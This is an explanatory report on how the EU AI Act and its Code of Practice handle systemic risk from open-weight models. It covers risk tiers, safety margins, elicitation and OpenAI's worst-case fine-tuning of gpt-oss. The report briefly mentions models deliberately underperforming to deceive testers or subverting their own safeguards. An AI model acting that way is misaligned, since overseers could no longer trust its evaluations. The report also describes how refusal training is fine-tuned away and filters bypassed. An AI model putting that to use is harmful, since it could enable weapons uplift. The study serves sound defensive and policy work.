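# Open-weight models and systemic-risk acceptance under the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

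## The AI Act, the Code and the release of model weights

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and most of it concerns AI systems, meaning finished products such as a program that ranks job applicants. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, which are large models that can do many different tasks and that other companies build into their own products. The Act adds duties about systemic risk for the most advanced of these models. The European Commission describes systemic risk in a Q&A as the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at a given time, or from other models with an equivalent impact.

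The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary guide to meeting the duties in that chapter. Its safety part centres on the provider's decision, before releasing a model, about whether the model's systemic risks are acceptable. The provider is the company or person that develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. The decision is easiest to picture for a company that keeps its model on its own servers, where it can watch how people use the model and change or withdraw it. Other companies publish the model for anyone to download, and give up most of that control.

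### What a provider gives away with the weights

A language model consists of a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, and a comparatively short program that combines them with a user's input to produce an output. Most parameters are weights, and people in the field use the two words almost interchangeably. During training, a computer processes huge amounts of text and gradually adjusts the parameters until the model predicts the text well. Whatever the model has learned, useful or dangerous, is stored in the weights.

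A provider can keep a model's weights private and let customers send requests through a website or programming interface, or it can put the weights online. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download or, in the Code's words, whose parameters are "publicly available for download". Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own or rented hardware, without an account and without the provider seeing what they do, and can pass copies on. They can also train the model further, which is called fine-tuning. Most fine-tuning is harmless. For example, a hospital might adapt a model to its own records, or a university might study how the model works inside. But people who have the weights can also alter the model's safeguards.

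Refusal training builds a safeguard into the model's weights. The developer trains the model on examples in which it declines dangerous requests, until it tends to decline them. This tendency is stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned, so further training can overwrite it. Someone who fine-tunes the model on examples of compliance can produce a version that complies with dangerous requests and keeps most of its other abilities.

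Filters are simpler to get around, because a person who has downloaded the weights can run the model without them. A filter is a separate program that checks requests and answers, and it normally runs on the provider's servers. Account bans and usage logs stop working for the same reason. A provider can publish a filter with the model, but the user chooses whether to turn it on.

The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) lists filtering, continuous monitoring, refusal training and phased access among the Code's measures for keeping risk acceptable over a model's life. Phased access, where a provider admits a few users first and more later, can delay publication but ends with it. The Code's security measures against theft and unauthorised access also apply only until the provider releases the model publicly or retires it, which is sensible for a public release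 because anyone can then download the model freely.

### Open weights and open-source licences

A model has open weights if its weights are publicly available, whatever its licence permits. The AI Act's open-source exemption also requires a free and open-source licence. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, a model qualifies if its licence allows access, use, modification and distribution, and if its weights and the information on its architecture and use are all public.

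Many open-weight releases could fall short of the Act's definition of open source. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines exclude licences that permit only non-commercial or research use, as the law firm BCLP notes in *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline*. They also exclude models that the provider monetises, and their definition of monetisation covers more than charging for the model. A model whose weights are released only for research is therefore open-weight but not open source under the Act.

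The licence matters much less for systemic risk. A clause against harmful use is unlikely to stop someone who wants help with a weapon, because it relies on users respecting the licence. Systemic risk depends on what people can do with the weights, so "open-weight" is the more useful category here, and "open source" matters mainly for deciding which documentation a provider must produce.

### Which models carry systemic-risk duties

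The European Commission's *Article 51* page lists two ways a model can enter the systemic-risk category. Either the model has "high impact capabilities", or the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Because this is hard to measure, under the Act a model is presumed to have them if its training used a total of more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, such as one multiplication).

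Engineers estimate the total by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data comes to

6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24,

which is just under the line. Doubling the parameters puts it well over. The bar for being a general-purpose model at all is a hundred times lower: the European Commission uses 10^23 operations as its indicator, together with the ability to generate language, or images or video from text.

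The presumption depends only on the compute used in training, so publishing a model's weights doesn't affect whether it applies. The legal definition of systemic risk is wider. It covers risks that have a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or their foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. The risk must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", as quoted from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* page. Open weights arguably fit this last condition well, because anyone can copy them and build on them.

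The European Commission's *Article 52* page sets out the procedure. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the high-impact condition or of learning that the model will meet it, so a provider planning a large enough training run may have to notify before the run is over. With the notification, it may argue that the model's specific characteristics mean that, exceptionally, it presents no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model stays in the systemic-risk category. The Commission can also designate models on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. A provider that objects to such a designation can ask for reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. The Commission must keep a public list of the models in the category.

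A provider almost certainly could not offer openness alone as the exceptional characteristic. According to Recital 104 of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, a systemic-risk model's transparency and open-source licence are not a sufficient reason to excuse the provider from its obligations.

### What the provider owes

Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build the model into their systems, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. The open-source exemption in Article 53(2) removes the first two duties but not the last two. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, so the provider of such a model must supply the same documentation whether the model is open or closed.

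It also owes the four duties of Article 55(1). RGPD's *Article 55* page gives the wording of the first two, and Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) has all four in short form:

1. Evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave.
2. Assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level that may come from developing the model, placing it on the market or using it.
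3. Monitor, document, report and address serious incidents.
4. Ensure adequate cybersecurity protection.

The second duty is most demanding for open-weight models because it covers risks from the model's use, and its wording makes no exception for use on other people's computers.

Responsibility also does not pass easily to the person who alters the model. Under the guidelines, a developer who significantly modifies a model may become a provider, and CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* gives the main test as whether the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model at the systemic-risk threshold, that is over 3 × 10^24 operations. Fine-tuning a model to remove its refusals takes a tiny fraction of this. The person who removes the safeguards will therefore normally not become a provider with duties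 under Article 55, though they may break other laws, and the original provider remains the only one who has to assess the risk.

### The Code of Practice

The Act states each of these duties in a few lines, and the Code supplies the detail. Work on the Code began in July 2024, and the European Commission counts more than 1,400 participants from industry, academia, civil society, rightsholders and member states. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, appointed thirteen independent experts to lead the drafting. They took it through three rounds of consultation, with over 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops. The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, later confirmed that the Code is an adequate voluntary tool for demonstrating compliance.

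The Code has three separately authored chapters, which the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page matches to articles of the Act. The Transparency and Copyright chapters cover Article 53 and concern all providers of general-purpose models. The Safety and Security chapter covers Article 55 and concerns only the few providers whose models carry systemic risk. Under that chapter, a signatory (a provider that has signed all or part of the Code) first writes a Framework with its risk criteria and procedures. For each model, it then identifies the systemic risks, analyses them, decides whether they are acceptable, applies safeguards, and reports to the AI Office.

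A provider may sign only some chapters of the Code. xAI, for example, signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Commission's list of signatories includes Mistral AI, which publishes the weights of many of its models, but not Meta, which develops the open-weight Llama models. Signing is optional, but providers that do not sign must still meet their obligations under the AI Act and show by other adequate means that they comply.

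### The timetable, and what changed in 2026

Three dates govern the rules, as the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page sets out.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Providers that place new general-purpose models on the market must meet their duties |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties, including with fines |
| 2 August 2027 | Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 must comply |

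A provider that published a model above the threshold in early 2025 has until August 2027 to bring it into compliance. This deadline is awkward for open weights because copies may have been circulating for more than two years by then.

Enforcement has begun. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

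Shortly before that, the EU amended the AI Act through a law known as the AI omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026. It is best known for delaying the rules for high-risk AI systems, which now start in December 2027 and August 2028. The delay does not extend to general-purpose models. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) leaves Articles 51 to 55 unchanged, so the 10^25 presumption, the limits of the open-source exemption and the three dates in the table all stand. Under the regulation, the Commission can no longer approve a code of practice through a formal implementing act, and instead publishes its assessment of whether the code is adequate.

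The threshold may still change, because Article 51 lets the Commission amend it without a new law. In February 2026, a review of the threshold was among the Commission's priorities for the year, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Two months later, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that the Commission had not committed to a change, although experts and governments had urged one and tens of models were about to exceed the threshold. A higher threshold would free some open-weight models from the presumption of systemic risk, and therefore from most of the Code's commitments.

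One passage of the omnibus does address open releases, in connection with its new ban on certain AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. If a system is not intended for such material, the ban applies only if people can produce it "without requiring significant technical modification" and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. When people get around those safeguards, the corrective measures expected of the provider depend partly on how it released the system, and the recital gives open-source releases as an example. Article 55 contains no such allowance, so a provider of an open-weight model with systemic risk cannot simply assume that it has no responsibility for retraining by strangers.

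### Acceptable risk without control

The Code allows a signatory to go ahead with a model only if it finds the systemic risks acceptable, with a margin for the chance that people get around its safeguards. If the risks later become unacceptable, the remedies include restricting use, withdrawing the model and adding safeguards. A company that runs its model on its own servers can do all of this within days. A company that has published the weights can take down its download page and issue a safer version, but copies already downloaded keep working. Before release, it therefore has to account for many problems that a closed provider could fix afterwards. It is difficult for the Code to specify what evidence a provider needs to call the risks of such a model acceptable when others can remove the safeguards and the provider cannot recall the model.

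## How a provider decides that systemic risk is acceptable

The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* sets out a four-step procedure for deciding whether systemic risk is acceptable. A signatory identifies the model's systemic risks, analyses each one, and uses criteria it set in advance to decide whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again from the first step. It must complete the procedure before placing a model on the market, and repeat it if something later undermines the result. Between these full assessments, it runs lighter tests at points it chooses, such as after a certain amount of training.

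The criteria belong in the signatory's Framework, which covers all its models. The signatory must approve the Framework at least two weeks before the release and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving it. The AI Office therefore has the criteria at least about a week before the release.

### Finding and analysing the risks

Every signatory must assess four risks, whatever its model is like:

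- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model enables attacks or accidents involving such weapons or materials, for instance by making them much easier for a beginner to obtain.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
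- **Harmful manipulation:** the model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

The signatory must also look for other risks that meet the Act's definition of systemic risk. Examples in the European Commission's chapter include major accidents, loss of privacy and concentration of power.

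Open weights come into the assessment at this stage. The chapter's long list of possible sources of systemic risk includes the provider's release and distribution strategy, the model's "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails", and the number and motivation of people who might misuse the model. A provider that plans to publish the weights should therefore treat publication as part of the risk from the beginning.

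For each risk, the signatory writes scenarios of how the harm could happen. It then gathers background information, such as past incidents and expert opinion, and tests the model. The tests can include sets of questions, attacks by skilled testers, and uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without the model's help. The signatory uses the scenarios, background information and test results to estimate how probable and severe the harm is.

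A signatory can express its estimate in words or numbers, so it never has to give a numerical probability of catastrophe. It may call a risk "moderate" or "critical", rate it on a grid as "unlikely" and "high impact", or give ranges for its probability in percent and its damage in euros.

### Risk tiers and the safety margin

Measure 4.1 has the rules for the acceptance determination, which is the provider's decision on whether the systemic risks are acceptable. For each of the four listed risks, the signatory must define risk tiers, or levels of systemic risk, that meet these conditions:

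1. Each tier describes what a model can do. The signatory may add other elements, such as what the model tends to do or an estimate of the risk.
2. The tiers are measurable.
3. The model has not yet reached at least one of them.

Because of the last condition, a provider's scale must always include a tier above the one its current model has reached. Measure 1.1 requires the Framework to describe in general terms the safeguards required at each tier. The Framework must also estimate when the provider will have a model beyond the highest tier its models have reached so far, and give the assumptions behind the estimate.

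The chapter lets a signatory use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable, but only for risks outside the four.

A model that reaches a high tier can still be acceptable if its safeguards are strong enough. The signatory must describe how it uses the tiers to judge each risk and the overall systemic risk, and justify why this ensures that both are acceptable. It must judge the overall risk as well because a model might be just within the limit on every risk and still be too dangerous. The chapter gives no formula for combining the risks.

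METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what a measurable tier looks like. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, wrote it as a template for developers. A model reaches the sample tier for cyber offence when it can solve, half of the time, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. METR notes that the Code does not prescribe this tier and that the template's safeguards may not be sufficient for it. One safeguard is to verify users' identities before giving them access to the model's advanced hacking abilities. This is impossible once anyone can download the weights, so a provider that copied the template unchanged could not release the weights of a model at this tier.

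When the signatory compares the model with its tiers, it must include a safety margin, which is an allowance for error and change. The margin has to cover three kinds of uncertainty:

- **Changes in the sources of risk.** For example, the model may become more capable after the assessment.
- **Errors in the assessment.** Testers may not have brought out everything the model can do, or similar assessments may have been inaccurate in the past.
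- **Failure of the safeguards.** People, or the model itself, may circumvent, deactivate or subvert them.

Suppose a company's testers find that its new model can solve hacking challenges of up to five hours, well below METR's eight-hour tier. But outsiders using the company's previous model soon solved challenges twice as long as its own testers had managed. A margin based on this experience would put the new model at ten hours, so the company should treat it as having reached the tier. This is only one way to set a margin, since the chapter requires it to be appropriate for the risk but doesn't prescribe a size or method.

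All three uncertainties are larger for an open-weight model. Other people can keep improving a published model for years, using methods that did not exist when the provider tested it. They can also remove its safeguards cheaply and in private. Arguably, an open-weight provider therefore needs a much wider safety margin than a closed one and should give little weight to safeguards that fine-tuning can remove. This is an inference from the margin's purpose, because Measure 4.1 does not mention open weights.

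### The decision and its written justification

Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may proceed with developing a model, using it or placing it on the market only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. A provider could therefore have to stop work on a model that it never meant to release.

A signatory must also act if it can reasonably foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable. Before proceeding, it must ensure that they "are and will remain acceptable". It can withhold, withdraw or recall the model, restrict its release or add safeguards, and it must repeat the assessment. A provider that expects a new tool to make its model's risks unacceptable within months can't publish the weights now and address those risks later.

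The signatory explains its decision in a Model Report, its report to the AI Office on a single model. Measure 7.2 requires three things in it:

- a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins
- the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold
- an account of how the provider made the decision, including any influence from outside evaluators or governments.

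For an open-weight model, the foreseeable conditions might include the discovery of a cheap way to restore dangerous knowledge that the developer had removed.

The AI Office receives the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market, without redactions unless national security law requires them. The chapter has no step at which the AI Office approves the release. If the AI Office considers a signatory to be acting in good faith, the full report may arrive up to 15 business days late. The signatory must then send an interim report without delay, which must include the justification but can leave the detailed test results for the full report. For an open-weight model, the AI Office might first see those results three weeks after the weights become public.

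The public may see much less, because under Measure 10.2 a signatory publishes summaries of its Framework and Model Reports only where this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk. The signatory may leave out sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken its safeguards.

### What the text leaves out

Under the European Commission's chapter, each signatory sets its own limits on risk. The chapter contains no numerical limit, such as a maximum acceptable probability of a mass-casualty attack, and names no capability that would bar a model from release.

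The chapter has no separate test for open weights. The same tiers, margin and justification apply to every model, and the provider must consider, among other facts, any plan to publish the weights. A provider might therefore judge the systemic risk acceptable if it offers a model through its own interface, but not if it offers the same model as a download.

The chapter does not ban open release either, and some of its provisions assume it will happen. For example, it lists publishing the parameters as one way a signatory may give independent evaluators access to a model. A provider's own criteria could still rule out open release for a particular model, and above some level of capability they probably should.

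### How signatories that publish weights set their tiers

Mistral AI does not appear to have published a Framework. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports that in mid-2025 the company had published only a framework for moderating users' inputs, without further capability testing. Not publishing a Framework does not necessarily breach the Code, because Measure 10.2 requires signatories to publish little. If Mistral AI has a model with systemic risk, it must give the AI Office its full Framework. But outsiders can't check which tiers the company uses or when it would keep a model closed.

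OpenAI keeps most of its models closed but has published the weights of some. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), released in May, is the public summary of its Framework under the Code. It has three tiers each for cyber offence, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and for loss of control. For biological and chemical risks, for example, a model reaches the middle tier when it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat. It reaches the top tier when it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or when it can produce a biological threat with laboratory tools and no human intervention.

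OpenAI's stated approach to uncertainty is fairly cautious. It treats the result of a single round of elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's full abilities, as a lower bound on those abilities. It also says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out. The final determination is a "holistic judgment" based on all the available evidence.

The document has no rule specific to open weights. OpenAI commits only to considering the release and distribution strategy when it chooses safeguards. Under a separate, older policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, it does not deploy a model with "High" capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. When OpenAI announced an open-weight model in 2025, it said it would test the model under this policy, and it later delayed the release over safety concerns, as Özcan and colleagues describe.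 The company evidently thought its general policy could cover an open release, but its summary under the Code does not explain how the decision would differ.

OpenAI has published no tiers for harmful manipulation, although Measure 4.1 requires them for all four risks. The version of the Framework that the AI Office receives may contain tiers that are missing from the summary. OpenAI calls its approach to this risk exploratory and argues that monitoring after deployment may work better than testing the model beforehand. That argument is weak for open-weight models, because OpenAI can't monitor conversations with a model that runs on someone else's computer.

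Google also publishes the weights of some models, and it deals with open release explicitly. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses "critical capability levels", at which a model could contribute to severe harm without safeguards, and lower "tracked" levels for significant but less severe harm. If a model has reached none of these levels, Google considers its risk acceptable. If it has reached a level for misuse, Google releases it only when two conditions hold:

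- Safeguards have brought the remaining risk to an acceptable level. For a critical level, Google also requires a safety case, which is a structured argument that the risk is acceptable.
- The weights are secure enough against theft and tampering, or Google judges that the benefits of releasing them openly "outweigh the risks".

The exception for open release applies only to the security condition, which makes sense because there is no point in guarding weights that the company is about to publish. The safeguards condition still applies, and an open-weight model would have difficulty meeting it. Google acknowledges that releasing the weights may allow people to remove any safeguards. Several of the safeguards it lists, such as user verification and account moderation, need a service that the company runs. Google may also consider what other public models can already do, which could make the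 condition easier to meet.

Google's test weighs benefits against risks, whereas Measure 4.1 of the Code is about whether the risks are acceptable and does not mention benefits. A model with enormous benefits could therefore pass Google's test while carrying an enormous risk. A signatory could perhaps cite benefits when explaining why it tolerates a certain level of risk, but it would still have to show that its criteria keep the risk itself acceptable.

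| Risk | OpenAI's published tiers | Google's published levels |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Three, from minor help for experts to new or fully automated threats | One tracked and one critical level, based on help for people with low to medium resources |
| Cyber offence | Three, from known methods to autonomous attacks on hardened targets | One critical level, for enough help with high-impact attacks to cause severe harm |
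| Harmful manipulation | None | One critical level, marked as exploratory |
| Loss of control | Three, mostly exploratory | One tracked level for stealth and awareness of its situation, and two critical levels for speeding up or automating AI research |

OpenAI's and Google's tiers are hard to compare. For example, OpenAI measures help with biological weapons against the tools available in 2021, while Google uses a world without generative AI as its baseline. Google's critical levels take judgement to apply because they depend on expected harm "at severe scale", whereas testers can check METR's eight-hour tier against a number.

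Many of the other signatories may not need a Framework. The European Commission lists 21 besides xAI, many of them small companies. The experts who led the drafting of the chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties, according to their statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page.

### Do developers set their own standard?

An obvious objection is that the company that wants to release a model also decides how much risk is acceptable. Özcan and colleagues complain that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release openly. In their main example, from 2025, Anthropic flagged potentially high chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks in its closed model Opus 4, while the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, which scored higher on a general capability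 index.

The example is limited because a general index does not measure how much a model helps with weapons, as the three authors acknowledge, and because DeepSeek is not on the list of signatories. The comparison shows how far developers' standards can differ without common rules, but not how far they would differ under the Code.

Competition could also lower the standards. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI reserves the option to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that overall risk does not increase. If several companies had such a clause, one such release could lead all of them to loosen their requirements.

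Defenders of the Code can reply that it is much stricter than the Act alone, which the Georgetown University research centre CSET considers relatively vague. A signatory can't ignore any of the four risks, use tiers that nobody can measure, or release a model without explaining why its risks are acceptable.

The signatory's Framework must also be state of the art, which the European Commission's chapter defines as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice. Best practice means the methods that providers of systemic-risk models accept as the best at a given time. A provider therefore can't defend a weak method by showing that its competitors use it too. According to a recital, a less advanced method is enough only if it can conclusively rule out the risk.

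This reply works well for methods but less well for the level of risk. Two providers could run the same tests, agree that a model has a 1% chance of contributing to a catastrophe, and still disagree about whether 1% is acceptable. Better science would not resolve the disagreement, because they disagree about how much danger a company may impose on other people. Requiring signatories to justify their criteria does not resolve it either, because they must show that the criteria ensure acceptable risk, and the chapter defines acceptable risk only by those criteria.

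Leaving out a numerical risk limit is defensible. Google notes that risk assessments often involve some subjective analysis because the science is still developing. If the Code set a limit of, say, one in a million, a provider could meet it by choosing optimistic assumptions, and the AI Office would have trouble proving it wrong. Tiers based on capabilities are easier to check, but someone still has to decide which capabilities make a model too dangerous to publish and which safeguards are enough.

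Much depends on how the AI Office assesses the justifications. It receives the signatories' Frameworks in full, so it can compare them and question a provider whose limits are much looser than the rest. This takes expert staff, and the chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the chapter called in their statement for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, according to the Future of Life Institute's page. They also recommended updating the chapter regularly, for example every two years, with guidance from the AI Office in between.

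The objection is strongest for open-weight models, because even a well-staffed AI Office may receive the provider's reasoning only on the day the weights are released, and the release cannot be undone. The provider's own standard is then in effect the last check before release, unless the AI Office uses the week or so when it has the Framework but the model is not yet public.

### An alternative: release in tiers

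In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, propose that a provider should open a model only as far as it can demonstrate that doing so is safe. This would take part of the decision about acceptable risk away from the provider. They wrote the paper in July 2025, shortly after the Commission published the Code, and it appeared as a preprint in February 2026.

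Most models could still have open weights. If a model exceeds defined safety thresholds but would be valuable to science, the developer would let only vetted researchers download it, much as UK Biobank gives approved researchers access to health data. Other people could experiment with the model in a sandbox, an isolated environment that doesn't give them the weights. A developer that can't release a model safely in any of these ways should not release it. The three authors accept that most of the world might then never have access to some models.

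The thresholds would come from outside the company. AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models, would develop them with specialists in fields such as biosecurity. Formal international standards could follow, though these take a long time to agree. In Europe, the authors suggest that the AI Office's network of model evaluators could develop frameworks specifically for open-weight models.

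This would fill two of the gaps in the Code by providing common thresholds and a set of options between a closed model and a public download. But *Beyond the Binary* does not say where the thresholds should be, and agreeing on them would be difficult. It compares two reports on AI and biological weapons, one from the research organisation RAND and one from the US National Academies. Both conclude that current systems can't fully automate the creation of such a weapon, but the RAND report presents the danger as much more urgent. Part of the difficulty is that the reports mainly cover different kinds of AI, so experts would first have to agree on what to measure.

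Vetted downloads can also leak. A researcher who has the weights can copy them, and a single leak would make a restricted release public. A sandbox avoids this, but it rules out much of what people want from open weights, such as running a model privately on their own hardware.

The Code allows a signatory to adopt a scheme like this but does not require it. Measure 4.1 lets the signatory choose its tiers, and the chapter already lists access for vetted users as a safeguard. If the safety institutes agreed on thresholds for open release, however, a signatory with much looser thresholds would find it hard to argue that its Framework was state of the art.

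## Which version of the model has to be judged

A company that trains a language model usually ends up with several versions of it. The public version refuses dangerous requests. The company also keeps a "helpful-only" version, which complies with almost everything, for internal testing. Other versions may have extra tools or be fine-tuned for programming or medicine. Some versions are much more dangerous than others, so a provider could reach opposite conclusions about the same model depending on which version it examines.

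### What "model" means in the Code

The glossary of the European Commission's Safety and Security chapter settles most of this. In the assessment of systemic risk, "model" generally means all the versions that together make up the risk. These include the most advanced versions, the same versions with few or no safeguards, and versions that are in wide use. A signatory therefore can't base its acceptance determination only on the version that refuses. (When the chapter compares one model with another, "model" means a single version.)

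The European Commission takes a similar approach to deciding which models belong in the systemic-risk category. Under its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a provider can't get a model out of the category by pointing to its safeguards, but may rely on them later, when it has to show that it is mitigating the risk.

How much a version without safeguards adds to the risk depends on who can get it. If a company keeps its weights private, its helpful-only version stays on its own servers. Outsiders would have to steal it or trick the public version into behaving like it, and the company can take the difficulty of both into account when it assesses the risk. Once the weights are public, other people can make an equivalent version and share it.

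The glossary doesn't say whether a version made by a stranger counts as a version of the provider's model, but a provider probably couldn't argue successfully that it doesn't. The provider could cite the guidelines, which treat later development as part of the same model when the provider does it or has it done, and say that "different considerations apply" when someone else modifies the model. But the chapter defines the use of a model as use by the signatory or by other people, and it lists the ease of removing a model's guardrails as a source of systemic risk. The rules on testing also require the provider to find out what such a stranger could achieve.

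### How hard the testers have to try

If a model refuses every question on a test of dangerous knowledge, it scores zero, even if it could answer them correctly. Elicitation is meant to prevent this. Testers can allow longer reasoning, give the model tools, write better instructions or fine-tune it.

Appendix 3.2 of the European Commission's chapter requires elicitation that is at least state of the art. It must minimise the risk that testers miss abilities or that the model deceives them, for example by deliberately doing badly. At a minimum, testers must match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model in the provider's risk scenarios, and the way people are expected to use the model, including the tools it will have.

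The standard about misuse is the one that applies differently to open and closed models, because people who misuse a hosted model normally can't fine-tune its refusals away. Appendix 3.2 does not mention open weights, but it follows from this standard that a provider planning to publish a model has to fine-tune it the way an attacker would and test the result.

The chapter leaves the provider to decide, in its scenarios, how capable an attacker to assume. For cybersecurity, it describes one type of attacker, roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation. That description concerns attempts to break into the provider's systems, but it might be a reasonable starting point for misuse as well.

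Appendix 3.4 requires that testers have adequate access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only version if one exists. They also need enough computing power, and enough engineering help to notice when a software bug or a refusal has lowered a score. Under the chapter, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests.

Under Appendix 3.5, qualified outside evaluators must test the model in addition to the provider's own staff. They must be financially independent of the provider and free to reach their own conclusions. The provider is exempt if the model is a "similarly safe or safer model", which adds no material risk compared with an accepted reference model, or if the provider searched early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. In the second case, the provider must allow for the extra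 uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The results go into the Model Report, which under Measure 7.3 must compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk with the model fully elicited. The report must also explain how testers elicited the model and how scores differ between versions, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. For a closed model, the comparison shows the AI Office how much the risk depends on the safeguards. For an open-weight model, it comes close to showing the risk before and after someone tampers with the release, and the AI Office should probably give most weight to the risk after tampering.

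### OpenAI's attempt to misuse its own model

OpenAI ran a test of this kind before it published the weights of its gpt-oss models in 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe fine-tuning the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. They object that developers of earlier open models mostly reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests, although a determined attacker would modify that version.

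The researchers imagined an attacker with strong technical skills, specialised data and a computing budget of perhaps several million dollars, who could not have trained a comparable model from scratch. To simulate this attacker, they used OpenAI's reinforcement learning methods, which reward a model for desired answers. In one round of training, they rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and it could keep its general abilities. Further training aimed to improve the model at hacking challenges, or at tasks relevant to biological threats, for which it had access to a web browser.

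The team compared the results with those of three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and of o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High" capability under its Preparedness Framework, so a model that scored below o3 would probably also be below "High". For biology, the team also had scores from human experts.

Fine-tuning made a large difference in biology. On a test that asked for long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it refused, while the fine-tuned model beat the experts' baseline of about 20%. On a test of finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, the fine-tuned model fell short of the experts' 54%, even after training aimed at this weakness. The fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On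 four other tests, run with the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, it was about level with o3 and roughly three to five points ahead of DeepSeek R1 with browsing.

Fine-tuning barely improved the model's hacking ability. Its scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, by no more than chance could explain, and stayed below o3's. No model could complete any of the five simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve three quarters of them. That many failures could expose someone attacking a live system, but would matter less to someone searching public code for flaws in private.

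The results differed because most of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and from browsing. The released model had never refused the hacking tests, and browsing rarely helped with them. When it failed, the causes were general, such as managing time badly and giving up too early, and a little extra training on hacking did not fix them. Testing only the released version would therefore have given a roughly correct result for hacking but a badly wrong one for biology.

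OpenAI had also tried to limit the model's biological knowledge from the start, by filtering hazardous material out of the training data and roughly halving the share of several biology datasets. The smaller share made no clear difference to the scores. The fine-tuned gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained on more biology data.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach "High" capability in either field. OpenAI then released the weights.

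### How far the study can be trusted

Wallace and colleagues list several reasons why they may have underestimated the model. Their training data was fairly small and had gaps, with no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They gave the model only simple tools. They did not try adding back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out, as an attacker might. Some of the hacking scores were noisy enough that small differences between models mean little.

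METR (2025), an outside evaluator, reviewed the method under a nondisclosure agreement and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI says it adopted nine of them. METR had marked six as urgent and considers five of these implemented. The sixth was to give clear criteria for when a model counts as "High". OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it did not share them. METR could therefore check whether OpenAI tried hard enough to bring out dangerous abilities, but could not tell how dangerous the model would have had to be for OpenAI to keep it closed.

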